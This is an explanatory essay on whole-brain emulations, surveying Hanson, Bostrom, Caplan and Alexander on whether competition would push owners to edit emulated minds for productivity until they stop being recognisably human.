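# Editing emulated minds for productivity and when edited emulations stop being human

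## What brain emulations are and which changes to them have been proposed

A brain emulation is a software model of one particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Philosophers and science fiction writers mostly call it an "upload", and the economist Robin Hanson, who has written about the idea since the 1990s, shortened "emulation" to "em". Nobody has built one. Most writing on the social side of the subject is about what would happen if somebody did. An emulation could do a person's job, its owner could copy it like any other program, and someone would eventually want to change it, for example so that it needed no sleep or never tired of the work. Writers disagree about which of those changes would make it stop being human.

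### Copying a brain without understanding it

Brain emulation requires three technologies, according to Hanson's talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012): large, fast computers, a way to scan a brain at fine spatial and chemical resolution, and a model of each type of brain cell that predicts how incoming signals change the cell and what signals it sends out. The first workable scans would probably destroy the original brain. In the method the philosopher David Chalmers describes in *Mind Uploading* (2014), technicians freeze the brain and record, layer by layer, where the neurons lie and how they connect. Programmers then fit a model to every recorded cell, reproduce the connections, and start the program with physical or virtual eyes, ears and body attached. If the cell models are good enough, the emulation talks and works as the original person would have.

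*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for models that reproduce the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail, and calls a model that only matches the brain's outputs a simulation. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which can imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

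Reproducing the causes does not require understanding them. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) compares the process to moving a program to a new type of computer, which a programmer can do by knowing only the programming language, without knowing how the program works. Someone who can model synapses and cells could likewise run a whole brain as an opaque emulation, meaning one that runs correctly although nobody understands how its parts produce thought. In the 2012 talk, Hanson treated early emulations as a "big opaque black box" that people can use or leave alone, with no way to extract the musical part or merge two copies that have diverged.

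Nobody has emulated a mammal's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues put work on mice and humans at the proof-of-concept stage and found the real progress in worms, flies and larval fish. The largest brain map to date, described in Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026), is of a male fruit fly. Patrick Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) responded to public excitement by pointing out that "we have not uploaded flies". Stanford's planned "digital twin" of the human brain, described in The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), is an AI model rather than an emulation. Its makers intend to train it on scans of about 100 people, and such scans cannot resolve single neurons.

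### What an owner could do with one

Because an emulation is software, its owner could copy it exactly. The two minds would start with the same memories and habits, then diverge as their experiences differed. The owner could just as easily save the emulation's state at a given moment, which is called a snapshot. Hanson (2016) estimates in *The Age of Em* that emulations could afford to store a copy of themselves every five minutes of experienced time. The owner could also reset an emulation by ending the running copy and starting a new one from a snapshot. The new copy would remember nothing that happened after the snapshot.

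Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, for speeds between a millionth and a million times that of a human. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation would experience a year in under nine hours.

Finally, an owner could edit an emulation, which means deliberately changing the emulated brain itself. The brain's opacity makes this difficult because an editor has to know, or guess, which part to change. Copying, saving, resetting and speeding up an emulation don't require that knowledge.

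### Why free copying pushes wages down

In Hanson's 1994 essay, someone offers to pay for a copy of an emulated contract lawyer. She is indifferent to having copies, so she agrees if the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. In an example with invented numbers, contract lawyers earn $100 an hour, one emulation's hardware, power and cooling cost $2 an hour, and she would find life worth living at $3. The first copies earn close to $100, so a lender who pays for them recovers the money quickly and pays for more. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers the wage, and she keeps agreeing until it reaches $3 for human lawyers and copies alike. If another lawyer's emulation would accept $2.10, the wage falls to $2.10 and copies of that lawyer fill the market instead. The wage stops falling at $2, because a copy that earns less cannot pay for the machine it runs on.

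At that floor, small differences in output determine which emulations can keep running. Suppose hardware costs $2 an hour, an ordinary emulation checks one contract an hour, and clients pay $2 a contract. A rival lineage that checks 1.1 an hour earns $2.20, twenty cents above its costs, so lenders fund copies of it until the extra supply pushes the price down to $2 ÷ 1.1, or about $1.82, where the rival only breaks even. The ordinary emulation now earns $1.82 an hour and owes $2. More generally, if hardware costs *c* an hour and the best lineage produces *Q* units an hour, the price falls to *c/Q*, and a lineage that produces some smaller amount *q* earns *cq/Q*, which is always less than *c*. A slightly slower human worker in a rich country can live on slightly lower pay because wages there are far above subsistence. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*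 (2010) reaches the same conclusion by looking at costs, arguing that a lineage with even a modest advantage can outbid the others for hardware until they can no longer afford to run.

Two other processes could lead to low wages. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), points out that average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population, and a population that reproduces by copying files could outgrow any economy. In Hanson's model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines at first raise wages by making people more useful at the jobs they still do, but once machines can take over most of those jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices.

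The argument depends on strong assumptions: free copying, standardised work and competition with little regulation. Hanson's estimate is looser than the toy model. Once there are 1,000 scanned people competing for jobs and 1,000 useful small edits, he expects nearly all wages to lie within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, which leaves some room for a lineage that is not quite the best. He also grants that a large family of copies may think too much alike to do well in creative trades. A law against copying could stop the fall in wages. Shulman doubts that national laws would last, since a country that allowed copying might double its economy in weeks and soon overpower its neighbours. Hanson thinks a global ban would need surveillance that is hard to manage. Where the assumptions do hold, competitors have to match a change that makes a worker ten per cent more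 productive.

### Selection, running conditions and edits

The simplest way for an owner to seek that ten per cent is selection, which means copying some people, or some saved states, more than others. It requires no change to the brain. Hanson suggested in 2012 that perhaps 300 people, about one in 23 million of a world population of seven billion, might supply most of the emulated workforce. He expected firms to look for the smartest and most conscientious. In the 1994 essay, lenders also select for temperament, seeking capable people who value life even when it is hard and who will work for very little. But selection can find only traits that someone already has or that a copy develops through its own experience.

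The second resource is control over how long, how often and how fast an unaltered brain runs. In Hanson's example, a firm makes a thousand copies of a plumber each morning. Every copy does one two-hour job, and then all but one of them end. The survivor takes the rest of the day off, so the firm gets about 2,000 hours of plumbing a day from a man who remembers working only two. Copies that exist for one short job are called task copies, or "spurs" in Hanson's work. Shulman would start them from a snapshot taken when the worker was at his best, rested and undistracted, and thinks this might multiply output several times over for tasks that take less than about an hour. Hanson puts the saving at a factor of two or three, but whatever the copy would have learned from the job is lost. Running an emulation faster raises its cost in proportion, but one manager running 21 times faster could replace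 the top 21 managers in a firm of 341 and would have fewer meetings to attend.

The mildest edits to an emulated brain are what Hanson calls tweaks, small changes comparable to a drug or to enlarging a brain region, which need little understanding of how the brain works. Shulman describes how an owner could find useful tweaks by trial and error. The owner would alter many copies in ways that mimic drugs, surgery or genetic changes, test them all, keep the few that work better and delete the rest. Shulman expects most of the altered copies to be impaired or mentally ill. Hanson had raised a cruder version in 1994, which would use the equivalent of drugs or even torture and repeated runs from the same starting point. He said that he did not advocate it, and he suspected that people already vary enough to make it unnecessary. If selection and short runs can supply nearly everything an employer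 wants, employers have little reason to edit, even when competition is fierce.

Five edits serve as test cases. Each would remove a common cause of lost productivity, and each has an alternative that doesn't change the brain.

- No need for sleep. Nobody works while asleep. Selection can find people who sleep little, and a task copy that starts rested and ends the same day never has to go to bed.
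- No boredom. Shulman counts boredom with repetitive tasks among the reasons why average output falls so far below peak output. A fresh copy for every task gets round this, while an edited worker could do the same task for years.
- No grief. Copies that end leave behind friends who miss them. Hanson's remedy is to copy whole teams and to end or retire them together, so that nobody loses anyone; the edit would take away the capacity to mourn.
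- Stronger motivation for the job. An owner could look for people who already love the work, or could edit a worker until it does. *The Age of Em* has a milder variant, in which emulations keep their human capacities but feel less inclination towards art, sex or parenting.
- Total loyalty, to the point of accepting deletion for the good of the group. Shulman would get it mainly by testing copies exhaustively and reusing a saved state that passes. Hanson replied on his blog, in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, that a copy can agree to the terms of its life before it exists, which takes far less than devotion.

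### Two senses of "human" and the question of moral standing

People who argue about whether an edited emulation is still human may be answering different questions. A being is human by descent if it comes from humans in the right way, whatever its traits. People can dispute what counts as the right way, and biologists' accounts of species may not cover descent through a brain scan. A being is human by traits if it has enough of the capacities and feelings typical of humans. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson uses both ideas when he describes emulations as recognisably human and asks readers to see the world from the emulations' side before disowning them as descendants.

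Moral standing is a separate matter. A being has it if its interests count for their own sake, and Bostrom ties that to consciousness. It seems to him to make no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, but he thinks a society of intricate, clever machines without any conscious beings would be, in a sense, uninhabited. Chalmers thinks a good enough functional copy of a brain would be conscious, though he is unsure whether it would be the same person as the original. He says that if the original is still alive, the copy presumably has some rights, but it is natural to deny it the original's claim to possessions and friends.

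Suppose that after many rounds of editing, one of the contract lawyer's copies never sleeps, mourns nobody and wants only to check contracts, but still suffers when a contract goes wrong. There is a fair case that it is human by descent, because an unbroken series of copies links it to a human brain. Judged by its traits, its humanity is doubtful at best. It still has moral standing on Bostrom's test because it suffers. If a further edit could remove all its experiences, including suffering, without affecting its contract work, the copy would lose that standing even though its descent would be unchanged.

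## Robin Hanson's case that working emulations stay recognisably human

Hanson doubts that owners could edit the contract lawyer's copies that far. In his introduction to *The Age of Em*, he predicts workers who remember a past, have friends and lovers, feel proud or ashamed, and in almost every case stay "near the range of human variation". The prediction covers an early period that might last only a calendar year or two, though emulations running at a thousand times human speed would experience it as millennia. He thinks something stranger may follow but says little about what it would be.

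### Few edits and a wide choice of people

Hanson starts from the premise that programmers would not understand how early emulations work. They therefore could not reorganise a mind, for instance by cutting out whatever earns no money and joining up the rest. They would have only the 1,000 or so useful tweaks that his wage estimate assumes. An owner could apply many of these to the same brain, so their limited number alone would not keep an emulation human. It matters more that each tweak adjusts something the brain already has, by making a region larger or smaller or an inclination stronger or weaker.

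Some readers doubt this limit. In the comments under the economist Bryan Caplan's review on Econlib (2016), one proposed keeping the intellect and removing self-awareness. Hanson answered that nobody knows of a self-awareness part that an editor could remove and leave the rest working. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he describes the brain's software as highly integrated, whereas programmers rely more on separate modules. If each part of a brain does many jobs, removing one breaks several things.

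In Hanson's account, employers would get the traits they want mostly by choosing whom to copy rather than by editing minds. He expects most wages to go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people, about one in eight million of those alive today, and compares them with Olympic gold medallists, billionaires and heads of state. They would tend to be clever, persistent, conscientious and calm, and also married, religious and early to rise, because he thinks people like that get more done. They would be very unusual as a group, but each would have the psychology of someone who once lived. If a worker became depressed or lovesick, the employer could go back to a snapshot from before the trouble began.

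Hanson expects tweaks to cause comparatively modest changes, such as a weaker inclination towards art, sex or parenting. Emulations don't need sex to reproduce, so some might suppress the desire, much as castration did in eunuchs, but he still expects demand for sex and lasting romantic partners.

Hanson expects features of the mind to last longest if they support social life, embody shared standards or are common to mammals. Emulations would work in teams and firms, where a quick worker who couldn't read a colleague's mood or follow the ordinary rules of conversation would be hard to use. In *Can Human-Like Software Win?* (2017), he similarly says that human minds already fit the languages, firms, laws and governments around them. Mammalian features would presumably last because they are old. Other parts of the brain evolved around them, so removing fear or attachment would probably disturb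 much else.

Hanson also thinks that many habits that look wasteful make workers more productive. In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, he responds to the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who expects competition to leave emulations "effectively inhuman". He argues that workers who take breaks get more done, and that the gain doesn't seem to depend much on their motivation. A wandering mind finds hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to the task in hand often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, and love and sex help with those. But his evidence comes from human workers, who can't be replaced with rested copies of themselves. If starting a fresh copy from a rested snapshot works as well as a break, the research on breaks gives employers a reason to use task copies rather than provide leisure. The point about relationships is harder to answer, because a copy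 that ends the same day has no time to build any.

### Foragers, farmers and emulations

Hanson grants that readers would find these lives strange, but replies that our ancestors would have found ours strange too. Foragers lived in bands of roughly 20 to 50 people, with norms against bragging, hoarding and open dominance. Farmers, from about 10,000 years ago, had less leisure and more tedious work, fought wars and kept stricter rules about sex. Much of this could feel wrong to a forager, and Hanson thinks people did it anyway because of pressure to conform and religions with moralising gods. Industrial wealth then weakened that pressure, and people in rich countries have drifted back towards forager attitudes to leisure and sex, though at work they accept orders and public rankings that most farmers would have refused. Emulations would be poor, so he expects their values to be more like those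 of farmers.

The history of farming and industry shows that humans can live in very different ways and think each of them normal, but it helps less with the question of editing. Farming and industry spread mainly because people learned new habits, whereas an emulation economy would make a huge number of copies of a few people and alter some of their brains. Hanson partly concedes this difference, saying that descendants of a tiny fraction of humanity would dominate the new society and that its gains would be shared less equally than those of recent transitions. He also notes that brains shrank during the farming era, so people's brains can change along with their way of life without anyone concluding that they are not human.

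Hanson asks readers to look at the em world as its residents would. They "find their world mundane and morally ambiguous", as people do now. Most would remember agreeing to the purpose for which they exist, and would recall plenty of recent leisure. Hanson concludes that being an emulation would seem good to most of them. That is a reasonable answer to somebody who imagines a workforce in constant misery, but a weaker one to somebody who worries about selection, since employers would choose people who accept such a life and leave out those who would have hated it.

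### Caplan's objections

Caplan, a colleague who approves of the book's method but not its results, thinks Hanson has misjudged both the past and the future. He sees "a largely constant human nature" in history and finds Shakespeare's characters at least as credible as modern ones. Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that this is a tiny point and little else in the book depends on it. He could have welcomed the objection, because if human nature stayed the same while people went from foraging to farming to office work, it might well survive another change of economy.

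Caplan's objection about selection weakens Hanson's case more. Hanson predicts how emulations will behave from how humans behave, yet he also says that employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asks why they would not pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. He thinks it is silly to discuss emulations' love lives or religion. Employers could get such workers by choosing whom to scan, without editing any minds.

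Hanson replies that workers have varied widely in how submissive they are and how long they work. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and historians still understand them by analogy with people today. He also points to the most productive people he knows, who are "not remotely" robot-like. When Caplan said that at least 90 per cent of the book's details were wrong, Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan published the results in *Hanson's Predictions* on Bet On It and lowered his figure to 80 per cent. Hanson reviewed the marking in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, set aside four of the 23 claims, and counted 12 disagreements in the other 19, or 63 per cent. Half of those 12 came from Caplan's assumption that emulations would be robot-like, which the exercise did not test.

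In his Econlib rejoinder, Caplan objects that nearly all the evidence about productive people concerns workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built a bomb quickly while fearing for their lives. Caplan admits that Soviet slave labour was normally unproductive, but says the camps existed to crush enemies rather than to produce things. He also argues that owners of emulations would know how much each worker could do from observing many near-identical copies. They could set a quota just within reach and avoid the wasteful punishments that come from guessing. In *Robin's Turing Test*, on Bet On It, he adds that docile slaves are more profitable than defiant ones because nobody has to spend resources on frightening them.

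Hanson reviews some of the research on slavery in Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery*. Owners relied on pain and close control for work such as rowing galleys, mining and picking cotton. For complex jobs, they more often gave slaves some discretion and a share of the income. Most em jobs would be complex, so he expects threats to be inefficient in most of them. He found no data on what buyers paid for docility, but psychologists class it with a passivity that is most strongly associated with neuroticism, and neurotic people are less productive. However, buyers in the American South paid more for a guarantee that a slave would not run away, as they did for artisan skills, so obedience had some market value.

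Hanson also argues that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment as emulations or be killed against their will (*Caplan Debate Status*, Overcoming Bias). This protects the early volunteers at most. Hanson admits in the slavery post that, if the law allowed it, an owner could copy a single productive emulation to supply a whole slave sector. He mentions the Soviet scientists in his summary of the debate but doesn't really answer the point, noting only that Caplan himself calls most Soviet slave labour unproductive.

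Selection alone could make emulations docile, but not robot-like. Even the most obedient workaholic gets upset when a parent dies, and has opinions and a sense of humour. Caplan's emulations are disturbed only by disappointing their makers, and have no personality "in a human sense". To get emulations like that, an owner would need to edit the brain or train it in some very unusual way, and Hanson's limit on tweaks would apply again.

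Caplan also worries about emulations that stay human. Many of their generations would fit into one human year, so if each generation had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humans' property, he puts the risk at around 40 per cent a year. Owners who believed him would have another reason to choose docile emulations. In reply, Hanson offers "a reasonable hope" that shared laws and social ties would protect humans, and does not dispute the arithmetic. After they debated in October 2016, he clarified in a comment on Econlib (2016) that he had meant to put the chance of extermination within a year at 30 per cent at most.

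The last objection is about the word "descendants". Hanson tells readers to stop reading if they see no point in imagining their descendants' lives. Caplan says that his descendants are biological humans, and that a neutral author would have given them about half the book. In a ten-point summary on Econlib, he estimates their share at about 2 per cent and asks why mere simulations would be conscious at all. Hanson treats this as a complaint about language and emphasis, answering that it would be awkward to avoid the word "people" and that very little happens to biological humans during the period. Neither answer gives a reason to count emulations as descendants. Where his case works, it supports the claim that emulations are human by traits, but he assumes that they are human by descent.

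### AI has overtaken one of the premises

Hanson assumed that when emulations arrived, AI built by other methods would be less than halfway to human ability. He estimated in *Researcher Returns Diminish* (Overcoming Bias) that such AI would take centuries to reach human ability at past rates of progress, and in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (AI Impacts) that it would take at least a century.

That premise has failed. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, describes a crisis among mathematicians after AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, along with many others. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again, although he still does chores such as unloading the dishwasher himself. Emulation is still far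 off. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that mapping a brain will cost about $1 a neuron by 2030. At that price, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in one human brain would cost about $86 billion, and the map would still have to be turned into a working emulation.

Cheap AI could make the contract lawyer unprofitable to run. Her hardware costs $2 an hour, and she checks one contract in that time. If an AI system checks a contract for 50 cents, the price falls to 50 cents and she earns a quarter of what she costs to run. A tweak that makes her ten per cent faster wouldn't help, because she would have to become four times as productive to break even. Lenders would stop paying for copies, and much of the commercial pressure to edit her would disappear along with her job. In work where emulations could still nearly compete, the pressure might be worse than Hanson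 supposed, because their AI rivals would need no sleep or leisure.

Hanson argues that some work would remain for emulations because, once they run on the same hardware as other software, they lose the handicap of a biological brain. He expects them to win back many jobs that humans had lost to computers. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen* he says that his book would stay relevant even if emulations earned only 10 per cent of world income, and he raises the chance of its being a useful guide from at least 5 per cent to 80 per cent. The exception would be if a single team invented a system that beat everything else at nearly all mental work, which he considers very unlikely. His argument can hold even if AI progress is fast, as long as emulated brains remain better value at a fair number of tasks. One advantage he claims for them is their fit with human language and institutions, but this looks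 smaller now that AI systems learn from human writing. Hanson was still presenting the scenario in 2026, when he gave a talk under the book's title at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico.

AI could also show people how to rebuild emulations. Hanson's emulations stay close to human largely because nobody knows how to do this. If AI systems work out how brains produce thought before anyone runs the first emulation, its owner could go far beyond a thousand small adjustments from the start.

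## The case that competition would strip emulations of what is human

An owner who understood how an emulation works could also take it apart. In his 2004 paper, Bostrom considers the long-run effects of competition once that ability exists. He argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that because evolution has so far led to consciousness, language and reason, it will keep leading to good outcomes. He describes two scenarios in which life keeps getting more intelligent and complex but loses the things people value about it. He argues that nobody has good grounds for ruling these scenarios out, though he doesn't claim that either will happen.

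### Minds that hire out their own thinking

Bostrom's outsourcing scenario begins, much like Hanson's, with some people uploading themselves and making many copies. Researchers then learn to isolate modules, the parts of a mind that do particular jobs, and connect them to modules from other people's minds. Modules built to a common standard work better with others and so earn more, which pushes everyone towards standardization. Uploads begin to rent modules for work they used to do themselves. An upload that needs arithmetic only for its accounts rents a little time on an arithmetic module. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and an "executive-module" to study its goals and manage its affairs. Some uploads would rather do their own thinking, but Bostrom expects more efficient rivals to displace them.

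An emulated contract lawyer in this market might rent a module that finds faulty clauses, then one that drafts better clauses, then one that deals with clients. Each time, she would delete the part of herself that she no longer used, to save on hardware. Each step would raise her income, but after enough of them, only the rented modules and the account that pays for them would remain. Bostrom compares such clusters to corporations and states, which people value only for their usefulness to human beings, because they assume that a corporation feels nothing beyond what its staff feel. A cluster of unconscious modules would be like a corporation with no staff, because nobody in it would feel anything.

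The scenario fails if abilities work best in bundles. A mathematics module might have to fit one particular language module, and both might have to fit the part that makes decisions, so standard parts would work badly. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no strong reason to expect it. Human-type minds, he writes, "may be optimal only given the constraints of human neurology". A biological brain cannot copy a good module from someone else, exchange large amounts of data directly with another brain, or adopt a design that neurons can't implement. Without those limits, the most efficient arrangement might be much smaller than a human mind, much larger, or just as complex but built differently. Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, lists people's inability to become mindless outsourcers among the limits that technology may remove.

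Hanson's emulations would be safe from most of this because they are opaque. They could buy outside services, as people buy calculators, but nobody could delete an emulation's own ability to do arithmetic without first locating it in the emulated brain. The outsourcing scenario therefore belongs to a later period than the one Hanson describes, unless AI research makes the two periods overlap.

### Conscious workers who never play

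In Bostrom's other scenario, workers stay conscious but give up everything they do for its own sake, such as joking, dancing, falling in love and making art. People are inclined to do these things because the inclinations helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. The inclinations may not help in an economy of uploads, where the best-paying work might be "non-stop high-intensity drudgery". Selection among workers could be enough to produce this outcome without anyone editing a brain.

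Bostrom argues that humans have avoided this so far partly because evolution is slow. Someone who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate sperm or eggs whenever a clinic would take them, but hardly anyone does. People's desires are suited to an older environment, and human generations are too long for selection to have caught up. Uploads could double their numbers in days, so the ones that most wanted to multiply would soon outnumber the rest. The argument that wages would fall to subsistence also depends on this speed of copying.

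*Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book on AI, notes that he leaves open whether the emulated drudges would be happy. They might be, because employers would probably select people who like work, happiness might make them work harder, and some present causes of misery, such as injury, would be gone. He objects to the scenario because even contented workers would be missing most of what gives life value.

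Play and art might survive as advertising. A peacock's tail is a reliable sign of health because only a healthy bird can carry it, and human wit or music may work in a similar way. Bostrom doubts that this would save them, because many such displays in nature exist to attract mates, and uploads reproduce by copying. Uploads might also have easier ways to prove their quality. Lenders already trust bank statements more than expensive watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would not need a display of wit. Even where display survived, it might not be worth having, as when chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, competed by destroying their own wealth in public.

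### Losing ground without dying out

Bostrom distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". Minds that value play might lose their resources to harder workers and die out. Or they might survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards zero. In an invented example, two owners start equally rich and earn 10 per cent a year. One reinvests everything, and the other spends a tenth of its income on parties and poetry, so its wealth grows by 9 per cent a year. After about 500 years the party-giver owns 1 per cent of their combined wealth, although it is far richer than when it started. If each year's growth happened in a week, its share would fall that far in less than ten years.

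Bostrom thinks even this would be a disaster, because the hard workers would use up resources that could have supported better lives. Someone who cares mainly about whether existing people do well could reasonably disagree.

Bostrom rejects trying to prevent either outcome by stopping such workers from appearing at all. It is easy to check that a copy is exact, but minds also change by learning and by combining modules in new ways, and some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to have more copies. He would rather tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their human range. The market wouldn't support such minds unaided, because each person who wanted them to exist in the distant future could leave the cost to everyone else. A single country couldn't sustain the policy for long either, because it would lower the country's output and countries without the policy would overtake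 it.

Bostrom's remedy is a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a lasting alliance, or a moral code that people shared widely enough to enforce. Because it would have no outside competitors, it could protect inefficient minds. Bostrom admits that it might also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

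Countries with long holidays have survived alongside harder-working ones for generations, so competition between states is not always as harsh as this argument requires. Bostrom again replies that populations that can copy themselves would quickly turn a small difference in output into a large one. He also suggests a protection that needs no world authority. An upload could copy itself before making a change and give the copy the power to reverse that change within a set time. This would help people who choose their own edits, but not a worker whose owner chooses them.

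### Alexander's three tweaks

Bostrom's outsourcers need a detailed science of the mind, but Alexander (2016) argues in *Book Review* that much cruder changes to Hanson's emulations would have nearly the same result. He had already written in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014) that fierce competition and the ability to edit minds must together remove whatever isn't as productive as possible, including love, family, art and hobbies.

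Alexander begins with sexual desire, which Hanson says some emulations might suppress. Alexander, a psychiatrist, points out that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil already does this, and he expects employers to adopt the equivalent almost immediately.

Alexander next considers stimulants such as Adderall, an amphetamine. People can't safely take them all the time because they can cause addiction and damage health. An emulation has no body to damage, and its owner can replace one that goes wrong with a saved copy. An owner who could apply the drug's effect to selected parts of the brain might also avoid many of the mental side effects. Alexander cites a song by Zack Davis in which an emulation that drafts contracts starts wondering about philosophy at work. The employer could raise its dose instead of ending the copy.

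The third tweak is wireheading, or direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres. An emulation that controlled this stimulation itself could feel good whenever it liked and would have no use for leisure. If the employer controlled it, the worker would feel good when the employer chose, which Alexander considers a more abject condition than slavery. In Caplan's version, on Econlib (2016), employers would instead threaten any copy that missed its quota with "horrible pain". A threatened worker still wants to be somewhere else, but an employer who controlled the worker's reward centres could make the worker want the task itself. Whether anyone could validly agree to such a change beforehand is a separate question.

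Like Shulman, Alexander thinks owners would quickly find useful tweaks by testing them on thousands of copies. Hanson's world also has few regulations, so if 99 per cent of people refused a tweak in horror, employers could copy the 1 per cent who accepted it.

### From workers with leisure to an economy with nobody in it

Alexander places these workers on a spectrum that starts with people as they are now, followed by emulations with leisure, emulations without it, and tweaked emulations that can think only about their task. He calls the far end the Ascended Economy, an idea he takes from the writer Nick Land, though he is not sure he has understood Land correctly.

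His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. At first its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to football. Then the company replaces its staff with robots and its inventor and executive with algorithms, because each change raises profits. Banks that lend only in order to grow replace the shareholders. Finally, other automated companies become the customers and put the batteries in trucks that carry raw materials to more factories. Output still rises, but nobody benefits from it.

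The computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, in *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, connects this economy with Bostrom's scenarios and says that nobody yet has good tools for analysing them. Alexander granted in a follow-up, *Ascended Economy*, that many readers had rightly questioned the idea. The doubtful step is that the last owners disappear. Like the owner who gives parties, a shareholder who spends profits on yachts will own a falling share of the economy, but that alone won't ruin him. Alexander expects that ordinary humans can live well on their investments, at least for a while, as the automated economy grows.

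Alexander also sees "almost no interesting difference" between an economy of fully tweaked emulations and one with nobody in it. He isn't sure what it would mean for such workers to be conscious, since they do nothing interesting with their consciousness. Bostrom distinguishes more sharply between his two scenarios. A worker who thinks only about spreadsheets can still be happy or miserable, and on Bostrom's view its welfare counts, whereas unconscious modules have no welfare.

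### Hanson's reply

Hanson replies on Overcoming Bias that Alexander has too little respect for how human minds work. He defends breaks, wandering thoughts and friendships as useful at work. He also argues that human habits and brain modules exist because they made our ancestors more competitive, and that it makes more sense to repair and reuse them than to start again.

Bostrom's point about evolution weakens this argument, because a feature that helped foragers may be useless or harmful in a new economy. Hanson allows for such cases in another Overcoming Bias post, on slavery. Plantation slaves plausibly produced more under threat of pain, and people can feel severe pain while living long, productive lives. He takes this as a sign that human pain signals no longer suit the modern world. He would therefore have to show, for each habit, whether it still helps.

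The evidence on breaks is weaker than his reply suggests. *Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) combined 22 samples, with 2,335 people, to test breaks of up to ten minutes. Breaks made people more energetic and less tired, each by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect on performance was about half as large and not statistically significant overall, though it was significant for less mentally demanding tasks. Longer breaks helped performance more, so ten minutes may be too short after demanding work.

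The evidence on stimulants favours Hanson. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy adults single doses of methylphenidate (the drug in Ritalin), dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo in separate sessions. The volunteers had to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit within a knapsack's weight limit. They put in more effort on the drugs, but each move gained less value and their final choices were slightly worse. People who gained more than average per move on the placebo tended to gain less than average on the drugs, so an employer who has copied only the best workers could make them less productive by simulating these drugs.

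But Bowman and colleagues tested single doses that acted on the whole brain, whereas Alexander imagines targeted effects that owners have refined over thousands of trials. *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”*, a review of the drugs' benefits and risks, also cites research in which methylphenidate made students more interested in monotonous exercises. Together, these results suggest that something like today's stimulants would suit repetitive work better than work that requires planning.

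Hanson's reply doesn't address reward switching. He comes closest in his Overcoming Bias post on slavery, where he argues that complete control works badly for complex jobs. Some of that argument would still apply. If an employer triggers the lawyer's reward each time she approves a contract, she will approve contracts whether or not she has read them, unless the employer can tell good work from bad. But slaves were also costly because they were poorly motivated and might escape or sabotage the work, and a worker who wants the reward above everything has little reason to do either. Reward switches would therefore be most useful in jobs where results are easy to measure.

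Hanson's other answer, on Overcoming Bias, is that most of the people we admire are workaholics, so it would be odd to find nothing of value in emulations that live for their work. His example is Alexander, a full-time psychiatrist who also writes long essays, and whom an em economy would want to copy much as he is. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks only leisure gives life value, but Alexander's complaint was about workers who are unable to think of anything but work. His essays were not part of his job at the clinic, and an employer who wanted only psychiatry from him would have a reason to raise the dose.

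### Edits that cost no productivity

Hanson's defence applies only to the human traits that make people better at their jobs. He accepts that there may be others that an owner could remove without making the work worse. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Alexander quotes, he says that tweaks might greatly reduce the desire for sex and close romantic bonds without lowering productivity, and that many of the most productive emulations might accept such tweaks.

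An edit that removes the desire for love can give a worker a competitive advantage by saving time, because an emulation pays for its hardware whether or not it is working. Suppose the contract lawyer spends one hour in ten on a love affair. She pays $2 for hardware in that hour and earns nothing. A copy that has lost the desire, and is just as good with contracts, works all ten hours and produces 11 per cent more for the same hardware bill. In the earlier example, an advantage of 10 per cent was enough to drive the ordinary worker out of business. To make up for the lost hour, the affair would have to make her 11 per cent better at contracts in the other nine. Love might do that for someone who depends on a team, but it is hard to believe that it would in every job.

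A reader commenting under Hanson's reply on Overcoming Bias makes a similar case about hardware. A company would have good reason to use an emulation that did the same work with 10 per cent less processing power. The researchers who found the edit could charge a licence fee of 5 per cent of wages across a whole industry, so many others would look for further savings. Some of these savings would have no noticeable effect, but others might come from parts of the brain that a contract lawyer doesn't need at work, such as those that let her enjoy music.

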